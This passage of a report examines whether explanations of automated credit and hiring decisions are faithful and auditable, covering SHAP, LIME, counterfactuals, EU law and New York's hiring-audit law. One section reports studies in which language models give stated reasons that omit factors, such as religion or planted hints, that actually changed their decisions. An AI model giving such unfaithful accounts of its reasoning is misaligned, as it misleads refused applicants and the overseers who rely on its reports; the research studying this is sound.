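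But without the missed payment, the applicant would have 60 points at Bank A, which would still refuse the loan, and 40 at Bank B, which would approve it. The SHAP values are calculated correctly but don't show this difference, because at Bank B the extra 80 points come from the combination of problems, and SHAP has to split them between two inputs.

With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order. For a model with d inputs, the share of input j is

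φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the average score once SHAP has revealed that set. Twenty inputs already have more than a million sets. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) notes that the cost grows exponentially, which is why practitioners use faster approximations such as KernelSHAP. Sovrano and colleagues' top marks for SHAP's faithfulness apply to the exact values, and they warn that approximations can be less faithful.

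*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* shows the effect of interactions between inputs in a model that predicts heart disease. For one patient, a plot of SHAP values suggested that the predicted risk rose with age, but when the researchers changed only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell. A likely reason is that the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, also changed with age. This can't happen in an additive model like Bank A's, where each input contributes separately.

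In another example from the same paper, patients of almost the same age had SHAP values for age with opposite signs. This casts doubt on SHAP's stability score of 4. Sovrano and colleagues define stability as similar cases receiving similar explanations, but they justify the score by saying that SHAP is usually stable for a fixed model and input, which is a weaker property.

### What does an explanation reveal about a model?

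The two banks illustrate a more general result. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked whether someone who receives an explanation learns anything substantial about the model. Their definition works in steps:

1. Take every model that the bank might be using, given what the applicant already knows.
2. Keep the models that would give this applicant the same score.
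3. Of those, keep the models that would also give the same explanation.

The explanation is informative if the group left after step 3 is less complex than the group left after step 2. Günther and colleagues measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a group of models can fit random answers. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of 20 people to decide who gets a loan. A complex group will probably contain a model that reproduces all 20 results, while a simple group probably won't.

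By this definition, an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still useless. If the bank tells an applicant that it refused them because their score was too high, this is true, but it rules out none of the models left after step 2. A legal duty of accuracy would not stop a bank from giving this answer, so the law would also need to require explanations to have some content.

The results depend on how complicated the model is allowed to be.

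| Explanation | Not informative if the model can be | Informative if the model must be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| The slope of the score at the applicant's position, which LIME approximates | Any smooth function | A function with limited slopes that change gradually |
| A counterfactual that gives one case with a different result | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A decision tree of limited depth |
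| A counterfactual with a guarantee that no smaller change would work | Informative even for these models | Informative |

SHAP fails on very deep trees because its values depend only on the overall average and on cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can treat those cases one way and all others in almost any other way. SHAP can be uninformative even for an additive model if each input's contribution can jump by any amount as the input changes.

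SHAP also tests a model on combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Günther and colleagues give an example in which changing a model's output for impossible cases changes the SHAP values without changing the prediction for any real case. A bank could use this to make a suspicious factor look harmless.

The proofs assume that the methods calculate everything exactly, so faster approximations would not help. Günther and colleagues conclude that local post-hoc explanations in their current form are hard to reconcile with the AI Act. They suggest that the provider could remedy this by either vouching that the model is simple or stating a region around the applicant within which the explanation stays much the same.

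This conclusion seems somewhat too strong. A real credit model has a limited size, so it isn't one of the unlimited trees in the proof. But an explanation of a large but limited model might count as informative under the definition and still reveal almost nothing, because the theory doesn't yet measure how much an explanation reveals. The result also matters little to someone who only wants to check their payment record.

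The range in which an explanation holds matters more when people use the explanation as advice. A bank might tell an applicant that an income of €57,000 would have been enough, but if its model is sufficiently erratic, €58,000 might lead to another refusal. The Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual like this could satisfy the GDPR. It would be much more useful if the company also had to state the range in which it holds, as the proposed explanation cards would.

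### Do different methods give the same reasons?

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. One dataset came from COMPAS, a US tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. For a neural network trained on that dataset, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally worse on a German credit dataset, perhaps because it had 20 inputs instead of seven.

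The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists, and 84% had run into such disagreements at work. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either resolved the disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When a bank's data scientists pick a favourite method, they are also choosing, perhaps without noticing, which reasons customers receive.

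More recent work finds similar problems, with some qualifications. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a complex model on 32,581 loan applications and compared how SHAP and LIME ranked its inputs. The two top tens had eight inputs in common, but the model had only 17 inputs, so two random top tens would share about six. The rankings had a correlation of 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this was chance.

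*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested what happens when a modeller replaces exact numbers with ranges, such as an age of 43 with "40 to 50". SHAP's values shifted enough to reorder inputs in the middle of the ranking. With five or more ranges, LIME's values changed no more than they did when the researchers simply reran it. The inputs at the top stayed the same throughout. This is reassuring for lenders that report only a few principal reasons, at least for this kind of change.

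Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because some methods measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method that measures a model's slope shouldn't be expected to always agree with one that compares the applicant with an average. It recommends first checking whether the two methods use the same output and the same baseline. This is sensible advice for an engineer, but an applicant who receives a list of reasons can't follow it.

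An explanation depends on the choice of model as well as the explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP values of models that made the same predictions, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of comparisons, the models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Rankings mostly agreed between models of the same type and differed mainly between types, such as decision trees and linear models. For one defendant whom two models rated high-risk, SHAP identified prior convictions as the main factor in one model and age in the other.

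Both of those explanations may be faithful, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. But this means a bank can change the reasons it gives by changing its model, even if it refuses exactly the same people. A rule about explanation methods wouldn't prevent this.

### Can language models explain their own decisions?

A language model that assesses applications can also write a fluent reason for each decision. That reason may be true of the applicant without being what determined the decision.

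In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on loan, hiring and university admission decisions. They made pairs of applications that differed in one detail, and looked for details that changed the decision but were missing from the model's stated reasons. On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion.

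The two applications in one pair had identical finances, but the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. The refused applicant would have received an explanation about debt, with correct figures, and could not have known that a sentence about religion had changed the decision. In the hiring test, the effects of gender and race that the model did not mention were mostly between 3 and 5 points, and favoured women and Black candidates.

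Other researchers test models' explanations by adding hints to questions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Some questions included a hint, such as a remark that the user favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's output acknowledged the hint's influence. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. Earlier tests with the same kinds of hints found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

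Young also searched for keywords and found that the models acknowledged the hints in about 87.5% of their working but only 28.6% of their final answers. This matters for deployers because customers normally see only the final answer. The exact figures depend on how the cases are classified, though. Three classification methods applied to the same 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

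*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints, which are artificial. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not fully faithful.

The best evidence in favour of these explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026). They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They collected decisions and explanations from 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Five other models then predicted the decisions in 7,000 slightly different cases, with and without the explanations.

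The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. For example, closing a third of the gap would raise a predictor from 70% to 80% correct. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by a different model that had made the same decision, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own workings. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading: all five predictors got the related case wrong after reading them. The rate was around 7% for the leading commercial models, with no clear improvement as models got larger.

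These findings are compatible with the less favourable ones, because an explanation can be right about most of what matters and still leave out a small effect of religion. But a lender has to explain individual refusals. If a 7% rate carried over to lending, about 700 of every 10,000 refusal letters would mislead readers about how the model treats similar people.

Some of the reasons models give for their choices are false. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between answers to questions about films and people, and then to name what was missing from an answer they had rejected. About 32% of the specific complaints were about facts that the text actually contained. When the fact really was missing, Rastogi also added it to see whether the model would change its choice. This worked better than adding an irrelevant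 sentence in one of three experiments, but the other two showed no clear difference.

A deployer that passes on such an explanation therefore can't assume that it describes the principles "actually applied", as the GDPR requires. To check, it could change the factor named in the explanation and run the application again. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so the deployer would have to repeat this test several times. The test would show if the named factor had no effect. To find other factors that affected the answer, the deployer would also have to vary details missing from the explanation, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

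It is safer to let a conventional model decide and use a language model only to write the letter, but the letter can still be wrong. Pratama and Tseng gave a language model the four main factors behind a credit score and told it to describe how they affected the risk. In a case they audited, it said three of the factors raised the risk when, according to the figures, they lowered it. The language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a better one would probably make this mistake less often. In this arrangement the bank also has the correct figures, so it can check every sentence against them before sending the letter, as Pratama and Tseng recommend.

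### Would a simpler model be good enough?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of post-hoc explanations, which she said can be "misleading and often wrong". If an explanation matched a complex model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the applicant can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Rudin also disputed the claim that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful, such as income or missed payments.

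The loss of accuracy matters to applicants as well as lenders, because lenders using a less accurate model refuse more people who would have repaid. Pratama and Tseng review a decade of credit-scoring comparisons and conclude that groups of decision trees beat logistic regression by a margin that is "material but not overwhelming". They also observe that lenders are unwilling to give up that margin.

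Their own results suggest that lenders should check how much such a margin matters in practice. Their complex model, which combined five others, ranked applicants by risk noticeably better than the best single model. At the cut-off for approving loans, however, it caught only six more defaults out of 1,422 than a well-tuned random forest, and reduced the cost of errors by less than 2%. The comparison shows that a better ranking score can make little difference to actual decisions, but not how much worse an interpretable model would have done, because both of these models are complex.

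For lending and similar uses, the sensible course is to train both kinds of model and use the complex one only if it prevents enough mistakes to justify its worse explanations. This follows the UK guidance described earlier, and a lender that already tests several models could do it cheaply.

Even with an interpretable model, the choice of reference group can change the main reason for a refusal, as in the earlier examples. A formula with hundreds of terms is interpretable only in theory. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing a model's mistakes.

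Simple models don't work for some tasks. An X-ray has millions of pixels, and none of them means anything on its own, so there is no variable like "missed payments" to put into a formula. Post-hoc methods for images highlight the areas that influenced the result. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a study of chest X-rays in which all seven methods tested did significantly worse than radiologists.

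Free text is a partial exception. An employer could have a language model extract facts from a CV, such as years of experience, and then score them with a simple formula. The applicant could check the facts and follow the calculation. But the model might still extract the facts in a biased way, and the formula would miss anything that doesn't fit into a list of facts.

### Which duties can organisations meet?

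The table sorts the main duties by what current methods can deliver.

| Duty | Can organisations meet it? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell people that the organisation uses a high-risk system (AI Act, Art. 26(11)) | Now, with any model | It needs no explanation method |
| Describe the system's role in the decision (AI Act, Art. 86) | Now, with any model | It concerns the organisation's own procedure |
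| Document the system's general logic and design (AI Act, Art. 11) | Now, with any model | The provider made these choices |
| Disclose which personal data went into the decision (GDPR, Art. 15) | Now, with any model | The organisation has the inputs |
| Give one change that would have altered the result (a possible answer under GDPR, Art. 15) | Now, with almost any model | The organisation can run the changed application and see |
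| Give the factors and their weights (Datenschutzbehörde; AI Act, Art. 86, on the broader reading) | With certainty only for simple models | Other models need estimates, and methods disagree |
| Give accurate principal reasons (Regulation B) | With certainty only for simple models | The same |
| Make a system "sufficiently transparent" (AI Act, Art. 13) | Nobody can tell without a standard | The Act sets no level |
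| Enable staff to "correctly interpret" a complex model's output (AI Act, Art. 14) | Nobody can tell without a standard | There is no agreed test of a correct interpretation |

Lenders that use complex models must also give factors and accurate reasons for their decisions. Their explanations may well be good enough, but there is no agreed way to test this. Researchers have proposed many measures of faithfulness, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* finds that these disagree with each other too. Until a standard specifies which measure to use, a lender can pick the one on which its explanations score best.

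## Can an auditor check whether an explanation is true?

An auditor who can run the model behind a decision can catch a plainly false explanation. Without that access, the auditor may need an impractical number of cases, and an applicant with a single letter can't check the explanation at all. EU authorities have the power to demand access, but it is less certain that they would use it, since New York City did little to enforce a simpler law on hiring software.

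### What would the auditor be checking?

An auditor could check whether a bank sent an explanation, whether the applicant could understand it, or whether it matched what the model did.

| Audit | Question | Evidence needed | What EU law provides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery | Did the bank explain its decision? | The request, the reply and their dates | A deadline under the GDPR, none under Article 86 of the AI Act |
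| Comprehension | Could the applicant understand the explanation? | Tests with readers | A duty to be clear, but no test |
| Faithfulness | Did the explanation match the model? | The data the model received, the model version, the settings of the explanation method, and a way to run the model | Under the GDPR, a duty to describe what the company "actually applied", but no measure or threshold |

Existing texts mostly support delivery audits, which check whether a bank replied to applicants and did so on time. An inspector can count late and missing replies from the bank's correspondence alone, and in the US, Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumers' applications and refusal notices for 25 months. But a delivery audit doesn't check the content of the replies, so a bank can pass even if its letters contain almost no explanation.

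For a comprehension audit, the auditor could show the bank's letters to people like its customers and ask them which record they would check, or what they would change before applying again. This would be fairly cheap, but it wouldn't show whether a letter was true.

A faithfulness audit needs much more evidence. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically, but it sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where they include some input data. A bank's log might therefore record the day the model ran but not the data it received, and without those data the auditor can't reconstruct the refusal.

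The auditor would also need query access, the ability to submit applications to the model and see the scores. The auditor could then test the explanation in the same way as a language model's stated reasons, by changing the factors that the bank named and others that it left out. If changing a named factor made no difference to the score, the explanation would probably be false, unless another factor was enough to produce the same score on its own. A typical credit model scores an application in a fraction of a second, so the auditor could run thousands of tests.

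With query access, the auditor has to trust that the answers come from the model that made the decisions. Internal access to the code and trained weights helps the auditor check this, if they can be compared with a reliable record of what the bank was using at the time.

### What can one applicant find out?

An applicant normally has only one decision and one explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to being turned away from a nightclub. A bouncer who rejects someone because of their skin colour won't admit it, and may blame their shoes instead. The person can confirm that they are wearing those shoes and that they didn't get in, but not that the shoes were the reason.

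Le Merrer and Trédan prove that the same is true of a model that people can only access remotely. Many models would reject a given applicant, including some that don't use the factor the company wants to hide. A single refusal doesn't show which of them the company used, so a reason that fits the applicant's data proves very little about the company's actual model.

This matters because lenders have a motive to mislead. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that an applicant could use an honest explanation to prove discrimination in court. It draws on Sebastian Bordt and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that companies can make post-hoc explanations misleading when their interests conflict with those of the recipients.

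Even accurate advice may go out of date before the applicant can follow it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* gives the example of a 32-year-old whom a bank advises by letter to save another $10,000. Saving $5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she has enough, and the bank doesn't tell her in the letter whether the advice will still hold at that age.

Someone who can submit many applications has a better chance of catching a false explanation. If two applicants differ only in a factor that the company says it doesn't use, and they get different results, the company's explanation is false. Le Merrer and Trédan tested how hard such pairs are to find, using 30 neural networks trained on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers. They treated employment, age, foreign status, and a combined entry for sex and personal status as the factors a lender might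 want to hide. Swapping all four between customers changed the result in 4.25% of cases, while swapping only the combined entry changed it in 0.27%.

They calculate that, at these rates, a tester would need 160 to 2,555 pairs to be reasonably sure of finding a contradiction if the model used the factors. They give the confidence level as 99%, but these numbers correspond to 99.9%. For 99%, 107 to 1,704 pairs would be enough. A contradiction is strong evidence against the company, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the company is honest. The company can also limit the number of queries or block anyone who sends too many.

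### How many explanations would an outsider need?

People could pool the explanations they receive, perhaps through a consumer group. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how much data an auditor would need to check them in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024). In their setup, each explanation consists of a simple rule and a region of similar people for whom the rule should hold. For example, a bank might tell someone that it refuses applicants who earn under €25,000 and have missed a payment. The auditor sees a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations, but can't choose the applicants or look inside the bank's model.

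To test a rule, the auditor needs other people who fall within its region. The most important quantity is therefore the share of all applicants in the smallest region, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the locality, λ. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of cases that is enough for an audit is

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

A rule counts as bad if it is wrong for more than a share γ of the people in a region. The auditor estimates the share of all explanations that are bad, with a permitted error of ε₂, and ε₁ sets how imprecise the threshold γ may be.

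Suppose γ is 10%, ε₁ is 0.5 and ε₂ is 0.05. The auditor then has to distinguish explanations that are wrong for under 5% of people from those that are wrong for over 15%, and is allowed to misjudge the share of bad explanations by up to five percentage points. If each region contains at least 1% of applicants, the formula gives about 40,000 cases, which a large bank has. It gives about 400 million, close to the population of the EU, if the smallest region contains one applicant in a million.

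Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also prove that, for any auditing method and almost any population, there is a model and a way of explaining it for which the audit fails at least a third of the time unless the number of cases grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

Regions can shrink exponentially as a model uses more inputs. In one example, a simple linear rule must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs.

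| Inputs | Largest possible region |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 person in 81 |
| 10 | 1 person in 19,683 |
| 20 | 1 person in about 1.16 billion |

With 20 inputs, a modest number for a credit model, an auditor would have to search more than a billion people to expect to find one other person in the region. The example is artificial because it places people on three nested spheres with alternating results, and real loan data may be much easier. The researchers think Anchors, which explains a decision with a short rule, can be audited when the data have only a few inputs, but they expect the problem to be severe for images.

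SHAP falls outside the analysis because its explanations don't include a region or a rule. This doesn't help an auditor, because a SHAP value alone gives an outsider no claim about similar people to test. The proposed explanation cards would give an auditor statements to test directly. According to one sample card, an applicant would get the loan by opening a savings account and putting 100 Deutschmarks in it, and more savings would also work as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account.

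Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users without access to the model can never guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy. This is right for subtle errors in complex models, but users who pool their explanations might still expose a careless company, for instance if customers with the same data received contradictory reasons. For this to work, enough people would have to share their financial records, and the company would have to keep the same model while they collected explanations.

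Fuller disclosure makes small samples much more useful. The court's expert in the Dun & Bradstreet case wanted at least 25 fully documented scores from other people. If the disclosed formula were wrong for 5% of customers, 25 random cases would have a 72% chance of revealing the error, and 100 cases would have a 99.4% chance.

### What can authorities demand?

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's other suggestion is a third-party auditor with more access to the model. EU law already has candidates for this role.

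| Provision | Who has the power | What they can obtain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Art. 58(1) | Data protection authorities | Any information they need for their tasks, including all personal data; audits; entry to premises and access to equipment, subject to procedural law |
| AI Act, Art. 21 | Competent national authorities | The provider's documentation and the logs under its control, on a reasoned request |
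| AI Act, Art. 74(12) | Market surveillance authorities | The provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, with remote technical access where appropriate |
| AI Act, Art. 74(13) | Market surveillance authorities | Source code, if they need it to assess the requirements for high-risk systems and other checks have proved insufficient |
| AI Act, Art. 77 | Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies | Documentation, and a test of the system organised by the market surveillance authority if the documentation isn't enough |

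For a bank's credit model, the market surveillance authority will normally be the financial supervisor, which already inspects banks and employs people who understand risk models. It is probably better equipped for this work than most data protection authorities.

The GDPR's powers suit explanations better than the AI Act's, because "any information" is broad enough to cover a model, its weights and the records of a refusal. Under the AI Act, an authority can demand source code only to assess the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which don't include Article 86. An authority that suspected a bank of sending false explanations would have to argue that the system also breached Article 13 or another of those requirements. The code alone might not be enough, because a neural network's behaviour depends on its trained weights, which Article 74 doesn't mention. Being able to query the model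 would be more useful, and "remote technical access" could arguably include that.

Inspection lets the company keep its trade secrets, and it needs far fewer cases than pooling. If a supervisor reruns 300 randomly chosen refusals and finds no false explanation, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the bank's explanations are false. The supervisor can also create test cases close to each applicant instead of waiting for similar people to apply.

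This calculation assumes that the supervisor has a clear test of what counts as false. The law doesn't supply one, and researchers disagree on what it should be. The calculation also assumes that the bank kept the right version of the model and the right data. The main cost is skilled staff. Applicants also have to trust the authority, because they can't repeat its tests.

### Can a bank prove its explanation without revealing its model?

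Yadav and colleagues propose that the bank prove each explanation to the customer cryptographically. Their system, ExpProof, uses two established tools. The first is a commitment, a string the bank publishes that reveals nothing about its model's weights but that no other weights would match. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone verify that a calculation is correct without seeing the private numbers in it.

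The bank commits to its model before any customers apply. Each customer then receives a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that the bank calculated the explanation correctly with the committed model. LIME depends on random samples. The bank and the customer each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine the samples, so neither side can pick a convenient set.

Such proofs are slow to produce, so Yadav and colleagues avoid repeating the whole calculation inside the proof. For example, LIME has to find the simple model that best fits its samples, but the proof only needs to show that the bank's answer is very close to the best one.

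The system was tested on three standard datasets with 14 to 23 inputs each. For neural networks with standard LIME, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The proofs were no larger than 13 kilobytes. A variant that first looks for the nearest case with the opposite result took almost five minutes.

At 1.5 minutes each, 10,000 proofs would take 250 hours, so one such server could handle that many applications a month. However, the networks in the experiment had only two layers of 16 units, or a few hundred weights, and the random forests had five or six trees. Many commercial models are far larger, and the experiment doesn't show how long proofs for them would take.

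A valid proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly, but not that LIME described the model faithfully. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't help if someone trained the committed model to produce misleading explanations. Ruling that out would require a separate proof about the training. The proof also can't show that a loan officer followed the model's output.

The commitment could be useful even without the proofs. If every bank had to deposit one whenever it changed its model, an inspector could later confirm that the model being tested was the one the bank used to refuse the applicant. This would cost little and would fix the main weakness of query access.

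### What happened in New York City?

Technical access does little good if companies can decide that a duty doesn't apply to them, or if nobody inspects the companies that accept it. New York City's Local Law 144 is a good case for examining both problems. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

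The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 requires employers only to report the ratio.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law could therefore cover only one of two employers that use the same software, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

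*Null Compliance* (2024) covers the first few months. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job applicant might. After checks, the researchers found 18 reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The 267 employers with open jobs in the city had published 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

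The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. They may not have used a covered tool, or may have sent notices by email. The researchers use the term "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether the absence of a public notice is lawful. When they contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample was largely employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

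The published results also looked suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. An employer might reasonably decide that a city penalty is a smaller risk than publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

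The state comptroller later examined the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

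Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that, in one test, the city told the caller to complain to the employer. They add that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. The 17 potential violations therefore came from companies that had at least tried to comply, and the city's review couldn't provide any information about employers that had published none.

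It is unclear how much more the city could have done. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells advice on these audits, report that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. The department cited limited resources and agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

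This evidence about explanations is only indirect, because Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to explain rejections. The city's failures were also mostly administrative, such as misdirected calls and unused procedures, so a competent authority might still be able to check explanations.

The scope of EU duties is a closer parallel. A provider can judge for itself that its system falls under an exception to high-risk status, though it must document that assessment and show it to authorities on request. A deployer can also claim that Article 86 doesn't apply because its staff didn't decide "on the basis of the output". A refused applicant who gets no explanation can't tell whether the bank was entitled to withhold one.

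*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules also leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers usually lease these tools, so neither they nor their auditors typically have direct access to the vendor's system. A bank that bought its scoring model could face the same difficulty when an inspector asks it to prove that an explanation is true.

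Enforcement in New York may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. But if the department still waits for complaints, it will depend on job applicants who often don't know that an employer used an algorithmic tool.

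## Would more detailed requirements work better?

More detailed requirements would probably produce better explanations, but only alongside a general duty of accuracy, because a bank can follow almost any detailed rule and still mislead an applicant. The main proposals fix different problems.

| Proposal | What it would fix | What it would leave open | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation Cards | Readers who conclude more from an explanation than the model supports | Whether the bank chose the most useful explanation | Extra analysis of the model |
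| A content list for each sector | Letters that omit what people need to contest a refusal | How to report factors that work together | Writing and updating many lists |
| A duty to use interpretable models | Explanations that misdescribe the model | The choice of reference group | Less accurate predictions in some cases |
| Limits on post-hoc explanations as evidence | Companies that rely on untested estimates | How much testing is enough | Tests, audits and certificates |
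| Records of the whole process | Mistakes made outside the model | Why the model gave this applicant this score | Storage, privacy risks and staff time |

### Explanation Cards

An Explanation Card is a short text on what readers can and can't conclude from an explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes the cards and was written largely by the researchers who proved that standard explanations can reveal very little about complex models. They want the company, not the reader, to work out what an explanation means.

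The 32-year-old from the earlier example, whom a bank advised to save another $10,000, is likely to assume that saving even more would also work (what the researchers call monotonicity) and that the advice will still hold if other facts, such as her age, change in the meantime (stability of the counterfactual). She may also assume that people with a similar age, income and savings would get the same advice (stability around the input).

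None of this has to be true. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict people's incomes from US survey data. For one person, the prediction turned positive at the working hours the counterfactual recommended, but turned negative again at longer hours.

They define both kinds of stability with a box, which sets a lower and upper limit for each input. A counterfactual is stable if the model approves everyone in some box around it. It is stable around the input if there is a box around the applicant in which the model refuses everyone but would approve each of them after the same change. The researchers prove that, for continuous models, a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative in the sense defined earlier, even if it is monotone. Either kind is enough to make it informative. But the proof holds for a box of any size,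 so the card has to state the limits. The applicant could then see, for example, that advice was useless because it held only for savings between $14,000 and $14,010.

The sample loan card mentioned earlier covers all three assumptions in about 140 words. It includes the advice to put 100 Deutschmarks in a savings account and not to open a checking account. The applicant also learns that housing and other loans make no difference, but that a new job or another dependant might. Applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings get the same refusal and advice.

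A bank might not want to publish some of this. The age limit suggests that the model has a cut-off at 26.5, which could help someone build a discrimination claim. The warning about other changes is the weakest part, because an applicant who changes jobs learns only that the advice may no longer work.

The researchers could read the limits directly off the model because it was a single decision tree, in which each branch sets a limit on one input. But people can often follow a small tree without a card, so cards are easiest to produce for the models where applicants need them least. With a neural network, a bank could test thousands of input combinations within a card's limits and still miss one that the model refuses. The researchers also haven't yet tested whether cards reduce misunderstandings. Each explanation method and use needs its own design.

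The legal argument is modest. Cards could be part of the information that software companies owe deployers under Article 13 of the AI Act. A bank could then use the card to write its explanation under Article 86. This would partly restore the link that the negotiators dropped between the two articles, but only if software companies chose to supply cards or a harmonised standard called for them.

### Content lists for particular sectors

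Deciding what an explanation should contain is easier when its readers and purpose are known. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) test how far this helps with US credit refusals in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed for choosing the reasons given in a refusal notice. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, compares the applicant with an approved profile, and uses a version of SHAP to divide the difference in score among the factors. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares.

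The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated this with a profile much stronger than a borderline approval. Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing the applicant with a profile close to the pass mark, because the notice should explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving them. This also shows applicants where they fell short of qualifying, and Regulation B's official comments already allow it. The argument is good, and a rule for lenders could include this comparison now. In the earlier credit example, the missed payment would become the main reason for the refusal.

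Factors that interact are harder to handle. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points of risk but add nothing separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and credit applications. But correcting either omitted factor would remove 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

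Shanklin and colleagues don't find a general rule that solves this. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example, but it would fail if either of two problems were enough to trigger the same penalty. A content list could instead require lenders to report both problems together as a single reason.

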